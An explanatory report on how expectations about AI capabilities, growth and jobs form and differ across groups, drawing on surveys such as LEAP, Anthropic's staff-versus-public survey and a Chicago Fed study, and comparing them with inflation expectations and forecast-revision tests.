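# How expectations about AI progress form, spread and affect decisions

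## What expectations about AI progress are, and why inflation is the comparison

An expectation about AI progress is a belief about what AI systems will be able to do at some future date, or about how they will affect growth, jobs and wages. Companies, workers, investors and governments act on such beliefs long before anyone can check them. In 2023, for example, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that AI and automation might replace about 30% of positions at the company over five years, and that IBM expected to slow or pause hiring for such roles. For 2026, the company planned to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, including software developers, according to Thubron's *IBM says it will triple entry-level hiring*. AI already did part of the work IBM's juniors used to do, so managers rewrote the jobs, and junior engineers now spend less time on routine code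 and more with customers. In Expansión's *Arvind Krishna, CEO de IBM* (2026), Krishna gave two expectations as reasons for the increase. He expected the business to grow, and AI tools to give someone with a year at the firm the level of experience that once took five or ten.

Microsoft, by contrast, had slowed its hiring of graduates and juniors, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in November 2026. It would first move existing staff into the right roles. Nadella expects firms to give each employee an allowance of AI use and to add another person only once the first has used it up. He thought every company might come to look like this, but said it was too early to speak of a long-term trend (IT之家, *纳德拉承认微软放缓应届生招聘，AI 时代年轻人的第一份工作更难拿*, 2026, a Chinese technology news item). In January he had said that AI would act as a mentor and make graduates productive sooner, which is close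 to Krishna's argument for hiring them. *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company* (Arshad, 2026) quotes Nadella on how opinion about AI and programming had swung from disbelief that AI could ever write software, to a belief that it could write all of it, to the view that engineers will thrive in teams organised differently.

Both men sell AI, so their public reasons deserve some suspicion. For example, a forecast that firms will spend the AI budget before they hire is good for Microsoft's sales. Still, both companies had much the same AI systems available to them in 2026, but they differed in their circumstances and in what their managers thought would come next.

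### Four things that one word covers

Krishna's belief that AI will shorten a beginner's learning curve is a *capability expectation*, a belief about what AI systems will be able to do and by when. His belief that clerical departments will need fewer people while engineering and sales need more is an *economic expectation*, a belief about what AI will do to growth, productivity, jobs or wages. People can easily hold one without the other. In September 2026, 97% of the chief economists surveyed by the World Economic Forum expected AI adoption to keep rising, but only 69% expected meaningful productivity gains, according to Dubai Chronicle's *Global Economy Stabilizing in 2026, WEF Report Finds* (2026). So at least 28% expected adoption to keep rising without saying they expected meaningful productivity gains.

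*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, divides the path from AI capability to its wider effects into three stages. First a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that developed it. Then firms build it into products and routines. Finally it affects productivity, labour markets or the balance of power between states. AI researchers mostly forecast the first stage and economists the last, so a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Electricity's productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after it was first adopted. Software spreads faster than electrical wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the lag for AI may not be as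 long.

A *timeline* is a forecast of the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability. People usually quote it as a single year, which leaves out most of the forecast. The level is most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that does most intellectual work as well as skilled people do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports AGI forecasts collected in April and May 2026 by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median answers were a 25% chance that it arrives in 2039 or earlier, 50% in 2050 or earlier and 75% in 2065 or earlier.

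Quoting 2050 as the forecast is a little misleading, because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not come this century. If the median answers are combined as though one person had given them, the chance of AGI is 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. A government planning for the 2030s may care far more about the 20% chance by 2039 than about the median date. The 2050 date is also a *consensus forecast*, the mean or median of a group's forecasts, which no particular member need hold.

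A *scenario* is a described course of events for people to think through, with or without a probability attached. Sarma and colleagues want governments to use AGI forecasts mainly as scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is; they ask whether it is plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. Problems arise when a survey turns scenarios into forecasts. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked what share of panellists would eventually pick each one as the best match for actual progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) argues that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI, so no scenario matches the view of a sceptic who expects less progress.

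*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* raises a second objection, correctly pointing out that the share of a panel that will choose a scenario differs from the probability that the scenario comes true. Someone certain that progress will end up just on the moderate side of the line could put the moderate scenario's probability near 100% and still expect only 55% of the panel to choose it. The LEAP team changed its wording and maintained that its main findings stand.

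### Why economists watch expected inflation

Economists have spent decades on a similar problem. They study what people expect inflation to be because people set wages and prices in advance. A union that signs a one-year pay deal in January has to guess what prices will do by December. A firm printing next year's catalogue has to guess what its suppliers and competitors will charge. If both guess 5%, wages and catalogue prices rise by about 5%, and the guess helps produce the inflation. Weber's *Subjective Inflation Expectations and Monetary Policy Communication* lists the decisions that expected inflation affects: households' spending, saving and wage bargaining, and firms' investment, hiring and pricing.

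The textbook summary is the expectations-augmented Phillips curve:

π = πᵉ − a(u − u*)

Here π is actual inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they set wages and prices, u is the unemployment rate, and u* is the rate at which the labour market pushes inflation neither up nor down. The number a is how strongly inflation responds when unemployment differs from u*. Suppose a is 0.5 and u* is 4%. With unemployment at 4%, the second term is zero, so inflation is whatever people expected, whether that was 2% or 5%, even if nothing else in the economy differs. Now suppose the central bank wants to bring inflation down from 5% to 2% within the year while people still expect 5%. Then 2 = 5 − 0.5(u − 4), so unemployment has to be 10%. If people had expected 2%, unemployment could have stayed at 4%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why central bankers care so much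 about what people expect.

The curve assumes that inflation moves one for one with expectations. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2024), in *The Causal Effects of Inflation Expectations on Households' Beliefs and Actions*, follow the economist Iván Werning in warning that such economy-wide equations already contain restrictions on what people believe, so they can't simply be used to predict what would happen if everyone came to expect more inflation. It is better to start with what individuals do. In an experiment that gave randomly chosen American households facts about inflation, each extra percentage point of expected inflation led to about 1% more spending on non-durable goods over the next three to six months. This fits the theory that people buy before prices rise. But the same households became less likely to buy large durable goods, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Later work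 in Europe suggests that this is because people who expect higher inflation also become less certain about it, and uncertain people put off big purchases.

Expectations about AI matter for the same reason as expectations about inflation, which is that people fix their plans in advance. A student picks a degree four years before using it, a company decides how many juniors to hire this year based on the experienced staff it expects to need in the 2030s, and a data centre takes years to pay for itself. It is harder to say whether these plans then affect AI progress, as wage deals affect prices.

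### Whom to ask, and what a target adds

Evidence on expected inflation comes from households, firms, professional forecasters and financial markets. Central banks run large household surveys, such as the European Central Bank's monthly survey of about 19,000 households in 11 countries. Researchers also survey firms, but it is hard to get a random sample of senior executives to answer. Professional forecasters publish their predictions. In October 2026, with oil above $100 a barrel, more than 500 economists in a Reuters poll raised their 2027 inflation forecasts for 31 of 50 economies, according to UA.News' *Economists raise 2027 inflation forecasts for 31 economies* (2026). The evidence from financial markets is chiefly the gap in yield between ordinary government bonds and bonds that compensate their holders for inflation.

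For a long time central banks looked mostly at the inflation expectations of professional forecasters and financial markets. Weber thinks this was a mistake, for a reason that will also matter for AI. Professionals often take their forecasts straight from the central bank, so when their forecasts match the bank's, that may show only that they listen to it. Households and firms make the decisions that the bank is trying to influence, and they pay attention to other things. Americans who ranked their sources of information about inflation put their own grocery shopping far ahead of anything else, with family and friends second.

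An inflation target, such as the US Federal Reserve's 2%, gives all these people a number to base their expectations on. Suppose inflation is 2% and a jump in oil prices adds three percentage points for one year, taking it to 5%. If wage bargainers trust the target, they go on expecting 2%, and the Phillips curve implies that inflation returns to 2% the next year. If they instead expect another year of 5%, inflation stays at 5% after the oil shock has ended, and only higher unemployment will bring it down. Economists call long-run expectations *anchored* when a temporary shock like this doesn't change them.

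It is less clear how well ordinary people's inflation expectations are anchored. In 2018, after years of low inflation, Weber and two co-authors asked 25,000 Americans what inflation rate the Federal Reserve was aiming for. Fewer than 20% gave a figure around 2%, and almost 40% gave one above 10%. An inflation target clearly does not work by everyone knowing it, and the comparison with AI should not idealise how people form inflation expectations.

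### The instruments for AI

The closest thing to a regular survey of professionals about AI is LEAP, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg, Canedy and colleagues, 2025). It records in numbers what computer scientists, economists, people in the technology industry and the general public believe about AI's abilities, adoption and effects. LEAP runs surveys monthly and repeats some questions to track how the same people's beliefs change.

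LEAP also includes *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But 300 days ahead is far short of 2050, and skill at forecasting next year's elections may not help much with an event that has no precedent. Sarma and colleagues point to a tournament on existential risk in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion.

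Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect predictions from anyone, score them once the outcome is known and publish a combined forecast that changes from day to day. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), an analysis of about one million settled questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms found that forecasts broadly matched how often things happened across 12 subject areas, but with systematic bias in some of the most consequential ones. Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

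The forecasters are changing too, and a crowd forecast about AI may now come partly from AI. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in Metaculus's own summer contest, ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin so small that it could easily have been chance.

Surveys of firms and households cover plans and worries more than dates. Thubron cites one by the consultancy Korn Ferry, in which a third of companies said they plan to replace entry-level roles with AI. Asset prices are an indirect measure of expectations, because investors who expect AI to make the economy much richer, or particular companies much more profitable, should pay different prices for bonds and shares today. These investors are risking money on their expectations, but a share price also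 reflects interest rates, risk and much else, and the price alone doesn't show which belief moved it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes something closer to a price index. Its *time horizon* is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the AI system on the same tasks, and estimates its horizon at success rates of 50% and 80%. The horizon is much shorter at 80%. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at nearly five hours with a 50% success rate. At 80%, the longest horizon of any model was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026.

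### What the comparison must survive

Everyone who forecasts inflation is forecasting the same published index, with a known basket of goods and a known method. AGI has no such index. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in current use, some based on economic value, some on autonomy, and one on AI that automates AI research. LEAP's own definition is specific: a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But no official statistic will show when this has happened. The answer to the LEAP question depends on whether more than half of the panel agrees that it has, so forecasters have to predict the panel's future opinion as well as the technology.

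Wording alone can change a forecast by decades. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median for full automation of labour was 2116. It is hard to see how the two could be 69 years apart. Metaculus has a related problem. Its questions need concrete criteria so that someone can eventually settle them, but such criteria tend to describe an easier target, which leads to an earlier date. So some of the gap between a platform's forecast of 2033 and an expert panel's forecast of 2050 probably comes from different definitions.

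Inflation forecasts can also be checked more often than AGI forecasts. Inflation figures come out every month, so a forecaster who is always two points too high soon finds out. AGI will arrive only once, if at all, and until then nobody has a track record at predicting it. Smaller milestones help, and the time horizon is the best of them because it yields a new number with each model tested. But that number moves in jumps. The longest 80% horizon went from 1.5 hours to 3 hours and 6 minutes when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May 2026. The leading benchmarks also often reach their ceiling within two years of release, so forecasters need a new measure of AI progress much more often than they need a new measure of inflation.

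People learn about inflation and AI progress in different ways. Shoppers see prices for themselves, and even if they give too much weight to milk and petrol, those prices are real. A new AI capability first exists inside a company, where outsiders cannot see it. Its developers are best placed to know about it, but they also raise money and sell products on the strength of what others expect. Central banks have inside knowledge of their own plans too, but they do not have this commercial interest.

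The largest difference is that a central bank can act to make its forecast come true. It announces a 2% target, and if inflation drifts away, it raises or cuts interest rates until inflation comes back. No institution has a target for AI progress and the means to hit it. Governments can slow or subsidise development and laboratories can choose what to build, but none of them can promise that AI will be at a given level in 2030. AI progress also has no normal rate to which it returns after a shock. A steady expectation is therefore harder to justify for AI than for inflation. A household that keeps expecting 2% inflation through an oil shock has a central bank working to bring inflation back to that rate, whereas someone who keeps expecting AGI in 2050 through a run of surprising models may simply be slow to learn.

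## Who expects what, and where the groups disagree

A forecast of what AI will do to economic growth combines a belief about how capable AI will become with a belief about what AI that capable would do to the economy. Two people with very different growth forecasts may disagree about either one, and it helps to know which because different evidence is relevant to each. For example, a run of impressive new models should change the mind of someone who doubted that AI would improve, but it should have little effect on someone who expected those models and doubts that hospitals and builders will get more done with them.

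In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) agree with technologists that AI's capabilities are exploding and expect this to continue, but they expect a smaller effect on GDP growth. They think 4–5% a year is a reasonable forecast for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and that rates above 10% are extremely unlikely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year.

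### Two beliefs in one number

To see how each kind of disagreement works, suppose that AI progress is either rapid or not, and that a forecaster gives rapid progress a probability p. Then:

expected growth = p × (growth if progress is rapid) + (1 − p) × (growth otherwise)

The table shows four forecasters, all of whom expect growth of 2% if progress is not rapid. The numbers are only an illustration.

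| | Expects 4% growth if progress is rapid | Expects 10% growth if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Gives rapid progress a 20% chance | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Gives rapid progress a 60% chance | 3.2% | 6.8% |

The most cautious forecast is 4.4 percentage points below the boldest. If the cautious forecaster only came to think rapid AI progress more likely, the forecast would rise by 0.8 points. If they only came to think rapid progress would have a larger effect, the forecast would rise by 1.2 points. The other 2.4 points appear only when both beliefs change, because the size of the effect hardly changes the forecast of someone who thinks rapid progress won't happen. So a claim like "most of the disagreement is about capability" depends partly on how the researcher divides those 2.4 points between the two beliefs.

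One reason to expect only 4% growth from AI that outperforms people at most things is that the remaining work becomes a bottleneck. Suppose AI does half of the economy's work instantly and for free, while the other half, such as bathing patients and laying bricks, takes people as long as it does now. If the economy needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, output doubles once everyone moves to the work AI can't do, but it can't more than double, however good AI becomes at its half. Doubling over ten years means growth of about 7% a year, and doubling over twenty years means about 3.5%.

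The usual reply is that AI would also speed up research, including research into machines that can do the remaining half. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews models on both sides. In some of the models that Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek describe, AI automates research as well as production, so new ideas and new capital reinforce each other and growth keeps accelerating. Daron Acemoglu, by contrast, calculates that realistic near-term adoption of AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because most of the tasks it can now affect are low in value or hard to automate reliably. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel get 0.5 to 1.3 points, using estimates of the tasks that GPT-4 could do.

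### What people expect AI to be able to do

In August 2026 Anthropic asked the American public and its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults between 11 and 23 August and weighted their answers to match the adult population. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff, from every department, between 9 and 12 August.

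Respondents went through eight tasks, ranging from a routine email to a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and said when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional. The question was about what would be technically possible, whether or not any firm would use it. Among US adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Among Anthropic's staff, 91% did. (The public's figure was 44% when Morning Consult asked again in September.)

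Anthropic staff and US adults mostly agree about what AI can do now. About a quarter of each group think a current system can design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian report on the survey. But nine in ten staff expect AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of US adults. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of US adults think AI will never be able to do it, while at most 2% of staff think this about any task.

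TecnoAndroid argues that if Anthropic staff were more optimistic simply because they have better access to AI, they would also rate today's AI more highly. This is a good point, but staff could still have better information. Those who have watched successive internal models improve have learned about the speed of progress, even if they agree with everyone else about the current level. Staff may also have joined Anthropic because they already expected fast progress.

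Familiarity with AI explains some of the gap. Of the Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expect it to be able to do at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who have never used it. Among Anthropic's staff, the figure is 96%. High expectations may also cause part of the difference between American users and non-users, since people who expect a lot from AI have more reason to try it.

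The groups differed almost as much when asked about their own jobs. Employed Americans expected AI to be able to do an average of 28% of their working hours by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%. This comparison is less clean, because a plumber and a programmer who agree about AI could still give very different answers. But even Americans in computing, engineering and science gave an average of only 33%, or 40% if they used AI regularly.

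Karger and colleagues asked about capability differently. They recruited academic economists, employees of the organisations behind frontier AI models, policy researchers at US think tanks, superforecasters and members of the public, and published the results in March 2026 as a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Each respondent gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030:

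- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

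An ability counted only if AI had it as cheaply and reliably as people do. This standard is much harder to meet than the one in Anthropic's question about a Nobel-level discovery, which a single very expensive system might meet. Economists still gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance on average, and all five groups expected substantial advances. So an economist's low growth forecast is poor evidence that they expect little progress in AI.

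### What follows for growth

Respondents in Karger and colleagues' study then forecast the US economy, first taking everything into account and then assuming that each scenario had come true. In the first forecast, the median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, a little above the usual government and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Assuming rapid AI progress, the experts expected around 4%, and the economists among them 3.5%. The US economy grew at similar rates after the Second World War.

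Economists gave several reasons for forecasting growth close to past trends, including slow adoption, an ageing population and infrastructure shortages. But they disagreed much more about the rapid scenario than about growth overall, so their consensus forecast of 2.5% does not reflect how uncertain they were about what very capable AI would do.

Each person gave probabilities for the scenarios and forecasts within them, so Karger and colleagues could estimate how much each kind of belief contributed to the spread of long-run forecasts. They found that experts differed mainly over the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less over how soon it will arrive. This finding conflicts with the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about the pace of progress. Karger and colleagues also found more disagreement within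 each group than between the groups.

Anthropic's survey seems at first to support Cunningham, because its growth figures for the public and for staff are very far apart. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a detailed Korean summary of the survey by 박정환 (2026), reports that the median American's answers imply US GDP growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median staff member's imply 17.1%. The US economy grew by 2.2% in 2025. The calculation includes only the 3,259 adults and 1,093 staff who answered all the questions it required.

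Sacher and colleagues calculated the 5.4% and 17.1% figures with an economic model; nobody in either group predicted them. They put into the model each person's answers about what AI can do, how much people will use it, how much it will do without supervision, how much time it saves, and how long workers who lose their occupation take to find new work. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* explains that the model treats every job as a bundle of tasks. For a nurse, AI might help draft discharge instructions, take over charting patients' vital signs, and leave bathing patients unchanged. The model adds up such changes across the economy.

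This method runs everyone's answers through the same model, which applies a single theory of how changes in tasks affect GDP. An economist who expects very capable AI but persistent bottlenecks could express that doubt only indirectly, for example by giving a low answer on adoption. The calculation therefore can't show how much people disagree about the economics, because using one model removes most of that disagreement.

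박정환 also reports a breakdown of the growth gap from the appendix to Anthropic's study, in which beliefs about time savings contribute the most. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% say it cuts the time they need for suitable tasks to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Both groups may agree that AI can summarise a document, even though one has found that it saves far more time. Karger and colleagues would count this as a disagreement about economic effects rather than capability, because the Chicago Fed scenarios describe what AI can do, and a person who expects larger time savings would forecast higher growth within the same scenario.

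Counted that way, the two studies' findings are closer than they look. They still differ partly because the studies compared different people. Anthropic compared the public with people at one AI company, two groups that disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues were mostly explaining why experts disagree with one another, and those experts had similar views on capability but differed much more on growth.

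The difference between the two studies' growth rates for people in the AI industry is harder to explain. Employees of AI companies told Karger and colleagues that they expected about 2.5%, the same as everyone else. A few months later, the answers of Anthropic's staff implied 17.1%. Anthropic's staff may be unusually optimistic, and AI improved between the surveys. But the public's figure also more than doubled, from 2.5% to 5.4%, which suggests that the method matters a great deal. People asked for a growth rate probably start from normal rates, around 2%, and adjust a little. When they instead answer five questions about AI and a model calculates growth from their answers, the result isn't anchored to those rates.

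It is hard to know which figure is closer to what people really believe. The figure from direct questioning may reflect only that most people have never worked out what their views on AI imply. The figure from the model depends on how accurate the model is, and the staff's 17.1% is above even the 15% a year that growth reaches in Anthropic's own "extreme" scenario. Some economists who reviewed the model thought this scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model also leaves out policy responses, recessions and highly capable robots.

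Anthropic also describes the typical American's answers as amounting to a GDP in 2030 that is 10% higher than it would be without AI. That 10% is a difference in the size of the economy, not an annual growth rate. Spread evenly over four years, it adds about 2.4 percentage points to each year's growth. With ordinary growth of about 2%, that makes roughly 4.5% a year, though growth in 2030 itself can be 5.4% if the gains build up over time.

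### What follows for jobs

Most of Anthropic's staff expect US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while most American workers expect it to be around 8% or lower, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查：大多数员工相信到 2030 年 AI 能完成至少八成工作*. The rate was 4.2% at the time. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found that the strength of this link was very similar. They conclude that the groups probably disagree because they have seen AI do different things, not because they have different theories of the labour market.

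This is only a correlation, and a person who is generally impressed or alarmed by AI might give high answers to both questions. It also covers only unemployment, and two people who agree about how AI replaces workers can disagree about how much richer it makes the country. Still, it means that the public's lower forecast of unemployment doesn't come from believing that AI could do most of their work without affecting employment.

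People in charge of hiring expect much smaller changes. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives, mostly chief executives and finance directors, in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Central banks and universities asked them the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms were using AI, but about nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years. About as many said it had not affected productivity, which the survey measured as the volume of sales per employee.

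The same executives expected larger effects from AI over the next three years than in the past. On average, they predicted that over the whole period AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, or less than half a percentage point a year, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. That employment cut would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs at existing firms across the four countries, though new firms might create others.

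The executives' forecasts of their own sales and employment a year ahead have been quite accurate. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares American firms' predictions of their AI use with their later use from 2023 to 2026. It found that adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and recently close to their predictions. But a firm can predict whether it will use AI without knowing much about how AI will affect its business. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and in Anthropic's survey people who used AI less also expected less of it.

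Employees, by contrast, predicted that AI would *raise* employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, Yotzov and colleagues report. The difference from the executives' answer is only 1.2 percentage points, but the direction matters to someone deciding whether to retrain. Executives know more about hiring plans and employees know more about how the work gets done, so it isn't obvious who is better placed to judge.

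Ordinary people are not relaxed about AI and jobs. In October 2026 a survey of more than 7,300 US adults found that they expected AI to make the economy grow but not to add jobs (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). Perhaps people worry more about the country than about their own employer. Most of Anthropic's staff, for example, expect unemployment to reach levels that the United States has rarely seen, yet 95% of them expect Anthropic to have more employees in a year's time (NDTV, *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*). Both can be true, because a company that sells AI may grow while its customers shrink, and the forecasts are for different years. But what people expect for their own employer is a poor guide to what they expect for the economy.

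Economists are calmer about the next decade. In a Financial Times survey of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States, 54% expected AI to raise growth and productivity markedly in many or nearly all of the G20 countries within ten years, without mass unemployment, according to 聯合新聞網's *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業*. But the experts in Karger and colleagues' study expect a large change if progress is rapid, with the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one falling from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attribute about half of that fall to AI, or around 10 million lost jobs.

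People with similar forecasts can want different policies. Among the economists, 71.8% supported retraining for workers whom AI affects, but only 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee. The public supported both narrow measures, such as retraining, and broad ones, such as a basic income.

### How the questions shape the answers

Anthropic surveyed its own staff, which is an obvious objection to its study. TecnoAndroid points out that Anthropic sells AI in a market where a company's value depends largely on what people expect AI to do. Staff may also own shares, and they work with people who think as they do. It would be a mistake to treat 91% as the probability of a Nobel-level discovery, or to assume that staff at other laboratories would answer the same way.

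The objection is weaker against the claim that a gap exists. The study's aim was to measure what people at a leading AI company believe, and there is little reason to think they were pretending. Forecasting unemployment above 12% would also be an odd way to promote the company. Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist and a co-author of the study, says that Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so what happens there may happen elsewhere later. That may be true of software firms, but it is less convincing for hospitals and building companies, which can't reorganise themselves around Claude so easily.

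Anthropic's survey also let the public, but not staff, answer "don't know", although staff could skip questions. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. The public sample came from people who had signed up to an online panel, which excludes adults who don't use the internet and may well exclude some of those who expect least from AI. These differences could move the results by several points, but they could hardly produce a 52-point gap.

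The Chicago Fed study has the opposite problem. Its questionnaire showed respondents historical data, which may have pulled their forecasts towards past trends. This suspicion is reasonable because economists, AI company employees and the general public all had a median forecast of 2.5%. But the same experts went up to about 4% when they had to assume rapid progress, so the historical data didn't completely determine their answers. Many economists would have looked up past growth rates anyway, and think it right to start from them. Showing the historical data to a random half of respondents and comparing the two halves would test whether it affects forecasts.

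The wording of a question can shift forecasts by decades. In Katja Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, some estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median date was 2047. Others answered a similar question about every *occupation*, and their median date was 2116, 69 years later. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be the same or earlier.

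The researchers came from the same pool and answered at the same time, so new evidence about AI can't explain the difference. The word "occupation" may make people picture a particular surgeon or teacher, and all the reasons a machine couldn't take over. Whatever the cause, many of the answers can't have come from a settled view of the future.

Surveys disagree even about how many organisations use AI now. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that 88% of organisations used it in 2025, while a US Census survey put the figure at about 9% of firms in 2024, with larger employers given more weight. AI use grew in between, but Yotzov and colleagues think much of the difference comes from who answered. Paid online surveys attract people who falsely claim to be executives, and the people who fill in Census forms often aren't executives and may not know whether their firm uses AI.

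Wording probably can't explain why Anthropic's staff and the public gave such different answers, because they were asked mostly the same questions. Wording is a much bigger problem when comparing Anthropic's 17.1% with the Chicago Fed's 2.5%, so that difference may not reflect a change of opinion.

### Compared with disagreement about inflation

Households usually expect higher inflation than professional forecasters do, and their answers vary much more. The gap between the typical household and the typical professional is often a few percentage points, far smaller than the gap of nearly 12 points between the growth rates that Anthropic derived for its staff and for the public. However, the Chicago Fed study found no gap between the medians when it asked people directly for a growth rate, whereas inflation surveys do find a gap when they ask directly for an inflation rate.

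The public and Anthropic's staff have similar views of what current AI systems can do on hard tasks, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and how much time it saves. With inflation, people often disagree about the future because they disagree about the present. Those who expect high inflation tend to think it is already high, and they have usually been looking at food prices. A central bank can try to correct this by telling them the latest figure. A demonstration of today's best AI model may do less to reduce the disagreement between the public and Anthropic's staff, since they already view current systems similarly.

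Professional forecasters have a track record on inflation, so a household that disagrees with them has some reason to defer to them. No group has a comparable record on AI and growth. People at AI companies know the most about the technology, but they have a financial stake in it. Economists know the most about how earlier technologies affected growth, but they disagree with each other most about the scenario in which AI least resembles those technologies. A reader who trusted AI company staff to predict capabilities and economists to predict their effects would use the economists' forecast for rapid progress, about 3.5% growth a year. Moll and Imas, who also expect very capable AI, put growth at 4–5%.

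## How forecasts are revised as evidence arrives

People who disagree about AI should disagree less as evidence comes in, as long as each of them changes their forecast by about the right amount. It is hard to tell whether they do, because someone whose forecast barely moves after an impressive new model may be stubborn or may have expected a model like that. Economists have the same difficulty with inflation forecasts. In 2015 Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko published a test for this that needs only a group's forecasts and the actual outcomes.

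### A test for moving too little

The test uses two numbers for each quarter. The *revision* is how far the consensus forecast has moved since the previous quarter, when people were forecasting the same thing. The *error* is the eventual outcome minus the new consensus. With many quarters of data, one can fit a straight line through the pairs:

error = c + β × revision

If forecasters make good use of news, the revision doesn't help predict the error, and β is zero. If the consensus rises by one point and inflation then tends to come in a further point above it, β is 1, and the group should have moved twice as far. A negative β means the group tends to overshoot. The constant c is the average error when the consensus hasn't moved. A group that always guesses half a point too low has a positive c, but its β may still be zero.

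β also says something about how many people are paying attention. Suppose that a share λ of forecasters, chosen at random, miss the latest news and keep their old forecasts, while everyone else moves to the best available forecast, B. If the old consensus was F₀, the new one is:

F₁ = (1 − λ)B + λF₀

The consensus has moved by (1 − λ)(B − F₀) and is still λ(B − F₀) away from B. The distance left is therefore λ/(1 − λ) times the distance moved. Outcomes equal B on average, so the distance left is also the average error. This gives β = λ/(1 − λ), or λ = β/(1 + β).

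Suppose the consensus for next year's inflation is 2%, and news arrives that justifies 4%. If half the forecasters miss it, the consensus rises to 3%. The revision and the remaining error are both one percentage point, so β is 1. If a random half of the forecasters update in each following quarter, the consensus rises to 3.5% and then 3.75%, although nothing new has happened. An outsider who knew about the lag could have predicted both moves.

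For American professional forecasters of inflation, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated β at about 1.2. If forecasters update only occasionally, this means just over half of them don't update in a given quarter, so the average forecaster updates every six or seven months. That is hard to believe of people who follow inflation for a living. But β would be the same if they all saw the news, each through their own noisy data, and sensibly moved their forecasts only a little under halfway toward the new data. Economists call both versions *information rigidity*.

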